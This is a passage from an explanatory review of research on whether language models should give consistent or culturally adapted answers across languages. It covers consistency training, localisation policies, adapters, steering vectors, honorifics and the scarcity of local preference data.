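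To make the answers more consistent, the researchers had each model answer the same question in all eight languages. They took the most common answer, provided that the model gave it in at least two languages and there was no tie. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer that answer in every language. In languages where the model had given a different answer, they used that answer as the rejected one. In the other languages, they chose a rejected answer at random from the remaining options.

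The table shows the results before and after this training. In the tests with a stated nationality, the model's instructions told it to answer as a person from one of eight countries.

| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, no nationality | 0.309 → 0.405 | 0.409 → 0.484 | 0.581 → 0.658 |
| Consistency, stated nationality | 0.324 → 0.409 | 0.424 → 0.473 | 0.618 → 0.664 |
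| Answers that fit the stated nationality | 42.4% → 43.2% | 49.9% → 43.1% | 58.4% → 55.9% |
| Accuracy on BLEnD with places named | 62.7% → 62.4% | 69.8% → 62.0% | 72.7% → 71.1% |

All three models became more consistent, and the training also helped when they answered without a list of options. But the training lowered the share of Llama's answers that fitted the stated nationality by almost 7 points, and its cultural knowledge score by almost 8. A softer rule for choosing the common answer recovered most of those losses.

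Llama's results illustrate a distinction Resck and colleagues draw between giving the same answer in every language and giving an answer that suits the user. A model that answers "Cervantes" in every language is consistent, but it ignores the fact that the user is British. Training on the most common answer rewards agreement between languages, regardless of who the user is.

Resck and colleagues write that adapting to the language is often appropriate when no identity is stated, and they recommend consistency training only where the identity is explicit. But the questions they trained on mention neither a country nor a user, so their method teaches models to ignore the language in the same situation where Han and colleagues want models to take it into account.

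The two teams differ less in principle than in method. Han and colleagues consider a user whose language is all the model knows about them, while Resck and colleagues consider a user who has stated a nationality. Most real users fall somewhere between these two cases.

### One language in twenty countries

The language of a question can be a weak clue to which country's answer is wanted. For questions in Spanish, Han and colleagues count the answer for Spain as correct, whereas Resck and colleagues pair the language with Mexico. A model that gave Mexican answers to these questions would therefore score lower on localisation in the first study but match the expected country in the second. In Han and colleagues' original model, BLEnD accuracy was lowest in Arabic and Spanish, which are official languages in far more countries than the other four languages. Some answers marked wrong may have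 been good ones for a different country.

Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, point out that a medical question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. All three use the same language but have different clinical guidelines and resources.

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, tested how models answer questions that depend on location when the language is the only clue to the location. They wrote 44 questions, such as when the tax year ends, and collected the answers for 49 places. Spanish alone covered 20 places, including the United States. They put the questions to 32 models in 12 languages. When a model answered "911" to a Spanish question about the emergency number, it was right for Mexico and the United States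 but wrong for Spain, where the number is 112.

Within each language, the models favoured more populous places. Spanish answers fitted Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States more often than the mix of correct answers would predict, and fitted Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador less often. Using language as a clue to a user's location therefore works much better for someone in Mexico City than for someone in Tegucigalpa.

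The models also favoured American facts in every kind of language. Outside English, their responses included the American answer 50% of the time on average, compared with the 26% expected because some places share the American answer. Instruction-tuned models favoured American answers more than their base versions did, but spread their other answers more evenly between places. This supports Han and colleagues' finding with different questions and models, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of making languages more alike.

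Part of the increase is less worrying than it sounds, because tuned models tended to list answers for several countries, often including the United States. One model, asked in Korean for the international dialling code, gave the codes for South Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. Mor-Lan and colleagues count the American code as a gratuitous intrusion. Most people who write in Korean don't need it, but a list labelled by country is safer than a single wrong number. Models replaced the local answer with an American one in 6.5% of responses, while intrusions made up 17.5%.

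### A migrant who changes language

An Indonesian nurse who has moved to Seoul needs South Korea's emergency number, whichever language she asks in. A model that infers her location from her language gives her the right number if she asks in Korean, but Indonesia's number if she asks in Indonesian, as she might if she is frightened. A model that goes by her stated nationality is consistent but wrong, giving her Indonesia's number in both languages.

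Other questions from the same person call for a different rule, because her nationality, location and language are separate facts and which one matters depends on the question. If she asks which dishes people usually serve at a wedding, she might mean her cousin's wedding in Jakarta or a colleague's in Seoul. If she asks for an emergency number, the right answer depends on her location. If the model doesn't have her location, it should give the number for the most likely country, name that country, and tell her that numbers differ elsewhere.

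There is no dispute when the question names the country, because the correct answer is then the same in every language. *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen, 2026) addresses this case. Models sometimes answer questions about a country more accurately in its own language than in English. The researchers sampled several answers from Llama 3.1 8B in English and in the local language, and assumed that the language with more consistent answers was more reliable. They then translated the most typical answer from that language into the other and trained the model on the translation.

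Accuracy on BLEnD questions in English rose from 53.6% to 58.9%, and improved for all 16 countries and regions. Training can therefore spread local knowledge between languages without replacing it with American knowledge. But average accuracy in the local languages barely changed, and it fell from 24.6% to 21.3% in Hausa and from 16.6% to 13.4% in Assamese, two languages with very little training data.

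Specialists also disagree about whether answers should vary by language. Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether a model's medical answers should be consistent across languages or adapted to the medical approaches of each language's culture. On average across the three countries, 61% of language-technology researchers and 54% of medical professionals preferred consistent answers, but only 19% of anthropologists did. Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany preferred consistent answers, while 57% in the United States preferred adapted ones.

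Respondents to the survey had to choose between two statements, and neither proposed adapting the answer to the patient's country regardless of language, which national medical guidelines would require. For instance, doctors in the United States and in German-speaking countries use different tools to assess the risk of fractures from osteoporosis, so a German speaker being treated in Boston needs an answer that fits American practice.

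### What OpenAI lets vary

Developers have to choose a policy before there is agreement. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes one frontier model that the company offers to all countries and adapts to local languages, laws and norms. OpenAI says it will not allow its models to enable severe harms such as terrorism or mass surveillance in any country, or let anyone use them for manipulation or to erode participation in civic life.

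The company goes further for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, where localisation may change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the response must state what type of information is missing and why.

This rule presumably allows ChatGPT to give different emergency numbers in Madrid and Mexico City, since each is correct locally. It is harder to apply to manners. Anthropic found that Claude was warmer in Hindi and more rigorous in Russian, and if a warmer reply leaves out a criticism, the advice changes as well as the tone.

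OpenAI's first example of localisation is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses local curricula and teaching methods. OpenAI (2026) reports that the wider Estonian programme had reached more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers by May 2026, and that localising the tools was part of the next phase. This version is adapted to a school system, so it need not depend on language. A pupil in Tallinn who writes in Russian could still get help with the Estonian curriculum.

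A government may want a chatbot to reflect its politics as well as its curriculum. On the day OpenAI published its approach, Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that the company was fine-tuning a version for the government of the United Arab Emirates. It was meant to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect, possibly with restrictions on content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would express political views consistent with the monarchy's. The global version of ChatGPT would remain available in the country, with notices where local law restricts an answer.

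OpenAI's commitment on the balance of facts applies to its own consumer products, so it might not cover a chatbot built for a government ministry. The limits that apply everywhere rule out manipulation but do not mention political slant. Fine-tuning, unlike a notice about local law, could also change the model's answers in other languages. If political opinions spread from Arabic as they did from English in the manifesto experiment, a political line trained into the model's Arabic answers would probably appear in its English answers too.

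## Why giving each language its own values or manners is hard

If training a model to follow a political line in Arabic also changes its English answers, the developer could try to reverse the change in English with more training. But that training would also affect the Arabic answers and undo part of the intended change. The more strongly the two languages are connected in the model, the more training it takes to make their answers differ.

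### A calculation with two languages

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose one unit of training in Hindi moves a model's Hindi answers by 1 and its English answers by *a*, while one unit of training in English moves English by 1 and Hindi by *a*. With *h* units of Hindi training and *e* units of English training, the total changes are:

$$\Delta_{\text{Hindi}}=h+a\,e,\qquad \Delta_{\text{English}}=a\,h+e$$

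To move Hindi by 1 and leave English where it was, the first expression must equal 1 and the second must equal 0. The solution is:

$$h=\frac{1}{1-a^2},\qquad e=\frac{-a}{1-a^2}$$

A negative amount means training towards the opposite preference. The table gives the training needed for this goal and two others:

| Goal | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Move both languages by 1 | Hindi 0.67, English 0.67 | Hindi 0.53, English 0.53 |
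| Move Hindi by 1 and English by 0 | Hindi 1.33, English −0.67 | Hindi 5.26, English −4.74 |
| Move Hindi by 1 and English by −1 | Hindi 2, English −2 | Hindi 10, English −10 |

Training can separate the languages whenever *a* is below 1, but the amount needed rises steeply as *a* approaches 1. When *a* is 0.9, moving the languages in opposite directions takes 19 times as much training as moving them together.

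Large opposing updates also leave little room for error. Suppose a developer plans for *a* = 0.9 but the true value is 0.8. The planned 5.26 units of Hindi training and −4.74 units of English training would then move Hindi by 1.47 instead of 1, and English by −0.53 instead of 0. The updates would also affect other languages. If *a* is 0.9 as planned, and Spanish moves by 0.9 per unit of English training and 0.7 per unit of Hindi training, Spanish would move by −0.58 without any training in Spanish.

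For political opinions in western European languages, *a* may be close to 1, since Weeber and colleagues found that training on English manifestos shifted opinions in the other four languages about as much as in English.

### Contrasting examples in one model

The calculation treats *a* as fixed, which may be too pessimistic. Suppose a model is trained to prefer one answer in Hindi and the opposite in English. Since the model represents the language of its input, it might learn a preference that depends on the language, and *a* would fall during training.

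The language of a question can have a large effect on a model's political answers. In Barmettler's test on 48 Swiss referendums, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages 97.9% of the time, but a Mistral model did so only 50.0% of the time. The Mistral model voted yes on 17% of the referendums in German and 82% in Romansh, though it refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% is based on only about 28 answers. Presumably nobody set out to make the model vote this way, so the result doesn't show that a developer could control the effect.

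Even if a model can learn to separate two languages, it may do so slowly. In the earlier single-neuron illustration, if training reduces the squared error in small steps, the error in the change that both languages share shrinks at a rate of 1 + *a*, while the error in the difference between them shrinks at a rate of 1 − *a*. With *a* = 0.9, when the shared change is 95% complete, the difference is only about 15% complete. If a developer wanted to move Hindi by 1 and leave English unchanged, Hindi would at that point have moved by 0.55 and English by 0.40. The Hindi training would seem to have simply spread to English, although further training would eventually separate the two.

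In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) taught models to prioritize one value over another in five languages, though not in the same model. They had GPT-4o write 12,000 dilemmas, each setting two of three values (honesty, justice and autonomy) against each other. In one, a teenager must decide whether to tell their parents that a younger sibling has been lying about homework. They used Google Translate to translate the dilemmas into Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese.

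The researchers then fine-tuned small Llama 3.2 models, each on one language and one pair of values. The models chose the intended value at least 98% of the time on new dilemmas of the same kind, and more than 90% of the time on 60 dilemmas that people had written. A model can therefore readily learn a value preference in Hindi. But because each model was trained on only one language, the experiment didn't test whether one model can hold a preference in Hindi and its opposite in English.

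Agarwal and Choudhury also tried to reverse a preference without further training. Subtracting a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights gives a task vector, which is the whole change that training made. When they reversed this vector and added it to the original model, the model wrote garbage, because the vector also contained the ability to answer in the right format. To isolate that ability, they took two models with opposite preferences on a different pair of values and averaged their task vectors:

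$$\Delta_{\text{format}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta_{\text{justice}>\text{autonomy}}+\Delta_{\text{autonomy}>\text{justice}}\big)$$

The opposite preferences largely cancel in this average, leaving the shared ability. After the researchers removed the shared part from the first vector, reversing the rest worked well. In the larger model, the reversed preference was at least 97% as accurate as one learned through ordinary training, except for honesty against justice in Hindi, where it was 85% as accurate.

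The same cancellation could occur when a model is trained to have opposite preferences in two languages. If training in Hindi and training in English change the weights in similar ways, the preferences would largely cancel, and the model would answer dilemmas in the right format but have no clear preference in either language. Researchers could test this by adding two task vectors to one model, one favouring honesty in Hindi and the other favouring justice in English, and questioning it in both languages.

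A developer could instead state the preferred value in the prompt, but this was unreliable. When Agarwal and Choudhury told GPT-5 mini always to value honesty over justice, it chose honesty in 85.8% of the English dilemmas but only 61.8% of the Hindi ones. Without the instruction, it chose honesty in 64.5% of the Hindi dilemmas.

One model can learn from several countries at once. In *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B for a competition with questions about values in China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. A single adapter for all three countries averaged 79.6% accuracy, compared with 77.0% for a separate adapter per language. The shared adapter had some extra training data in Sinhala, the language of the Sri Lankan questions, but even without this data it scored 87.3% in Sinhala, compared with 83.4% for the separate Sinhala adapter.

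Sharing raised the average score, perhaps because there were only 203 Sri Lankan training questions. But each country had its own questions, and the prompts indicated the country, so the model never had to answer the same question differently in Chinese and Sinhala. The result therefore doesn't show that the model can keep the languages separate.

### Do cultures interfere with one another?

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CuMA* that a single set of weights can't represent groups that disagree, and they call the expected failure "mean collapse". If half of the training answers to a question are 1 and the other half are 5, a model that can produce only one bell curve of answers will fit them best with an average of 3, an answer nobody gave. Their proof assumes this single bell curve, but a language model can give different answers to users it can tell apart, so collapse is possible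 in real models but not inevitable.

The proposed alternative has eight small adapters and a router that picks two of them for each input, based on the text and a description of the user, such as a 55-year-old Buddhist living in Thailand. On questions from the World Values Survey, this system predicted 50.46% of people's answers correctly, compared with 45.25% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights in the same Llama model. Its predictions were also less uncertain. This fits the theory, but any method that predicted answers better would probably make less uncertain predictions too.

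*CuMA* separates people by background rather than by language. Two Hindi speakers with different backgrounds could get different adapters, and someone who switched from Hindi to English might keep the same ones. For the Indonesian nurse in Seoul, this would work better than guessing from language alone, if the model has an accurate description of her.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, compared training on one culture at a time with training on five together. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers to 50 World Values Survey questions, and separately on a larger set that an earlier project generated from such answers. They tested the models on two tasks per culture, such as detecting hate speech in Arabic or spam in Turkish. Their own system, CultureManager, trains a separate adapter for each culture on about 1,000 examples that GPT-4o wrote from web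 searches.

The scores are F1 scores out of 100, which are high only if a model finds most of the offending messages and raises few false alarms:

| Language of the tasks | Survey data, alone → together | Larger set, alone → together | CultureManager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 43.0 → 37.6 | 49.7 → 56.6 | 57.2 |
| Bengali | 49.2 → 48.3 | 46.3 → 49.3 | 51.5 |
| Chinese | 23.0 → 23.6 | 31.8 → 36.4 | 49.6 |
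| Spanish | 49.8 → 45.4 | 53.4 → 50.6 | 54.7 |
| Turkish | 52.6 → 44.5 | 58.5 → 57.9 | 61.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that cultures interfere with one another, but the evidence is mixed. Training on all five cultures together lowered the average from 43.5 to 39.9 with the survey data but raised it from 47.9 to 50.2 with the larger set. Some results also had standard deviations of up to 15 points between runs. Training one model on all of CultureManager's data led to greater losses. The researchers attribute this partly to the variety of task formats, so the tasks may have interfered with one another more than the cultures did.

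A model can get better at detecting Turkish spam without acquiring Turkish values. CultureManager's high scores mainly reflect training on examples that resemble the test. It beat the joint models, but it also beat the single-culture models, which had no other cultures to interfere with them, so reduced interference can't explain that second gain.

### Separate adapters

CultureManager chooses an adapter by prompting the underlying model to identify which culture a text belongs to, based on its language, expressions and context. The model chose correctly more than 95% of the time on most tasks. If a text fits none of the listed cultures, the original model answers without an adapter.

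Separate adapters therefore avoid the problem in the two-language calculation. A developer can train a Hindi adapter as strongly as necessary without changing English answers, as long as the software leaves that adapter out when the user writes in English. Two projects use similar designs. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) trains one adapter per culture, and *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) trains one per target language, on pairs that rank a local answer above an English-centred one.

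Separate adapters keep languages apart only if the software chooses the right one. When someone mixes Hindi and English in one message, as many people in India do, the right choice is unclear. If a user changes language halfway through a conversation, the model may contradict its earlier advice. Separate adapters also lose the benefit that Kotalawala and Jayatilleke found in sharing, which probably matters most for languages with little data. *From Surveys to Narratives* warns that an adapter for a culture with few examples may overfit, memorising them instead of learning anything general.

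### Steering towards Chinese values

Steering also leaves a model's weights unchanged. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it to push four models towards the twelve "core socialist values" that the Chinese government promotes, which include harmony, patriotism, freedom and the rule of law. The researchers had a DeepSeek model write dilemmas on topics from the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party. Each dilemma has one option that upholds a value and another that sacrifices it. Two reviewers filtered the dilemmas down to 14,400, which the team translated into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish.

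As in the steering experiments on local answers, each vector was the difference between two average activations, here one for options that uphold a value and one for options that sacrifice it. The researchers scaled each vector to length 1 and added it in the half of the layers where the two averages differed most. The models then rated, from 0 to 100, how closely the options that uphold a value resembled their own choice. Mistral's average rating in Chinese rose from 63.6 to 83.4.

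Vectors made from the Chinese dilemmas also raised the ratings in five other languages. This helps a developer who wants the same values in every language, but it means that deriving a vector from Chinese text does not limit its effect to Chinese. The method applies the vector only when the model's activations already point somewhat in its direction, which depends on the subject of the prompt, not its language. A developer could add a check for language, but then the software would be separating the languages, as it does with adapters, rather than anything the model had learned.

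The transfer may be weak evidence about distinctively Chinese values. The options that sacrifice a value generally put short-term or personal gain first, and people in most countries would prefer honesty or friendliness to selfishness. The vectors may therefore partly represent duty as opposed to self-interest. A stronger test would use dilemmas on which most people in China disagree with most people in another country, such as Spain.

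Before steering, Mistral supported these values less in Chinese than in any of the other languages, so writing in Chinese did not bring them out. In one dilemma, a county governor could approve a tourist resort that might damage wildlife habitats. Mistral rated how closely approving it in the name of local freedom matched its own choice, giving 0 out of 4 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. Steering towards one value can raise the scores in every language without letting a developer control the differences between them.

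### Manners that English does not mark

Training in English can't teach a model some kinds of politeness, because English lacks the distinctions they depend on. This is the opposite of the problem with opinions, which spread from English training to languages where the developer may not want them.

In Hindi, a speaker saying "She is a doctor" must choose whether to show respect. The respectful form is "ve chikitsak hain" and the ordinary form is "vaha chikitsak hai", with a different pronoun and verb. Bengali has a similar system. Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, studied these respectful forms, called honorifics, in 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language. GPT-4o labelled 77.9% of the Hindi articles and 86.6% of the Bengali ones as using honorifics. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 93% of a sample in Hindi and 85% in Bengali.

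The researchers then asked six language models to write short paragraphs about people and other beings, either directly in Hindi or Bengali, or in English first and then translated by the model. When writing directly in Bengali, most models often used honorifics more than Wikipedia does. In Hindi they often used them less, especially in translation. GPT-4o used them in only 56.1% of its Hindi translations that included a name. Translation from English is a good test because the English text doesn't indicate how much respect to show, so the model has to supply it.

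English preference data has the same gap. A DPO pair about a doctor can teach a model to prefer a clearer or kinder answer, but neither answer contains a Hindi honorific. Translating the pair doesn't help much. If the translator uses the respectful form in both the preferred and the rejected answer, the pair does little to teach the model to favour that form. If the forms differ by accident, the model may learn an unintended preference for one of them.

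Local text can also be biased. On Hindi Wikipedia, about 82% of men and 68% of women received honorifics. The gap was smaller in Bengali, at 88% and 85%. The Hindi article on Malala Yousafzai, unlike the Bengali one, does not use respectful forms for her. A model that copied Hindi usage would also copy this bias. Native speakers whom Mukherjee and colleagues consulted disagreed about which form to use for the same person, so a developer would have to choose a norm as well as teach it.

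The right form can also depend on who is listening. Korean traditionally has six speech levels, which speakers mark with sentence endings. *LoCar* (2026), a test of in-car assistants, covers the three most common. One suits strangers and formal occasions, while another is for close friends and family. A single rule for Korean would therefore fail some users, however well a model had learned it.

*LoCar* evaluates models but does not train them. A training study could show Korean speakers pairs of answers that differ only in speech level, tell them who is talking to whom, and ask which answer they prefer. The researchers would then train a model on these preferences and test it in both Korean and English. Confining the change to Korean should be easier for speech levels than for opinions, because English has no equivalent of the endings that mark them, but the training could still make the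 model's English more formal.

Other aspects of politeness do exist in English and could spread from it. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, asked people and three large models to give feedback on performances such as a piano piece. The models hedged and were indirect more often than people, even where people preferred to build rapport by giving compliments or showing interest. Yet human judges chose the models' answers over people's 66% of the time. If this style spread to other languages, their speakers would get a chatbot's version of English politeness, which differs from how English speakers themselves are polite.

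Models respond to politeness differently in different languages. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) varied how politely users phrased their requests to five models. Courteous or direct requests produced the best answers in English, deferential and indirect ones in Hindi, and assertive ones in Spanish. These results concern users' manners, but they suggest that training a model's own manners might be able to build on language-specific signals.

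A small evaluation of Claude found both language-specific habits and missing local content. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, Baluta (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 12 prompts three times in each of six European languages. One prompt was "They said it would be better if we didn't come. What should we do?" In German, Claude asked for more information all three times. According to the paper's results, it went straight to advice in Spanish, Italian and Romanian, but the discussion section describes the Spanish replies as also asking for context.

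When a prompt concerned someone in distress, only the German replies gave a crisis line number. But when Baluta asked in Romanian how to honour an elderly relative who had died, Claude mentioned none of the Orthodox customs that many Romanians would expect, such as the *parastas*, a memorial service. The reply read like a translation of general English advice. Claude seems to draw on local knowledge in some situations and not in others, without anyone having decided which.

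Baluta, an experienced language examiner, was the only assessor. There were only three replies per prompt, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The French replies had 30% more words than the German ones, but German often uses one compound word where French needs several, so the difference in content is probably smaller. The detailed analysis covered five of the twelve prompts, but not the one on switching between formal and informal language.

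### Too few local judgements

Every method needs examples of what speakers of each language prefer, but much of the available data, like that of Lee and colleagues, is translated from English. *MPO* (2025) also used Google Translate to extend English safety preferences to other languages. This is reasonable for safety, where developers want the same behaviour in every language. But translated pairs can't help give languages different values, because they push every language in the same direction, so in the two-language calculation they can only move Hindi and English together.

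When developers train a model on preferences in several languages at once, an example that improves the model in one language can make it worse in another. *CONGRAD* (2025) filters out examples that are likely to cause such conflicts. This makes sense if the model should behave the same way in every language. But if Hindi and English speakers prefer different answers, the filter might remove the examples needed to teach the difference.

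Generating data with a language model is cheaper than asking people. Xu and colleagues spent about $5,800 on all their dilemmas in six languages. But the data depends on how the model portrays a culture. CultureManager finds web pages with English search queries, has GPT-4o summarize them, and creates its examples from the summaries. Nobody checks the individual examples.

Text in the local language can also reflect another culture's assumptions. In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness of Large Language Models*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work by Naous and colleagues that found a strong Western bias in widely used text collections, including Wikipedia. In 2024, Naous and colleagues reported that even models trained only on Arabic favoured names, foods and other things associated with the West. Those models had no English training that could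 influence their Arabic, so completely separating the two languages would not by itself give a model the outlook of Arabic speakers.

There is also no simple rule for choosing better data. Masoud and colleagues fine-tuned three models on between 9 and 13 datasets in each of Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, then tested their knowledge of local facts, values and norms. They measured properties of each dataset, such as how varied its vocabulary was and how similar its examples were in meaning. Some of these properties were associated with better results, but which ones varied by model, language and test.

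*The Culture Funnel* (2026) warns that fine-tuning on small sets of cultural examples can also cause overfitting and make a model forget unrelated tasks. It proposes instead adding cultural markers to a much larger training set and removing them from half of the prompts. This could help the model keep cultures separate, since the markers identify each example's culture, but a developer would still need examples on which the cultures differ.

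Even good local data rarely contains a single local answer. Each Indonesian question in Kotalawala and Jayatilleke's competition came with votes from five citizens, and 72 of the 366 questions had two equally popular answers. Training on the majority answer gave 65.1% accuracy, while training on all five votes gave 68.9%. A developer who trains one set of "Indonesian values" into a model's Indonesian answers would override the views of many Indonesian speakers.
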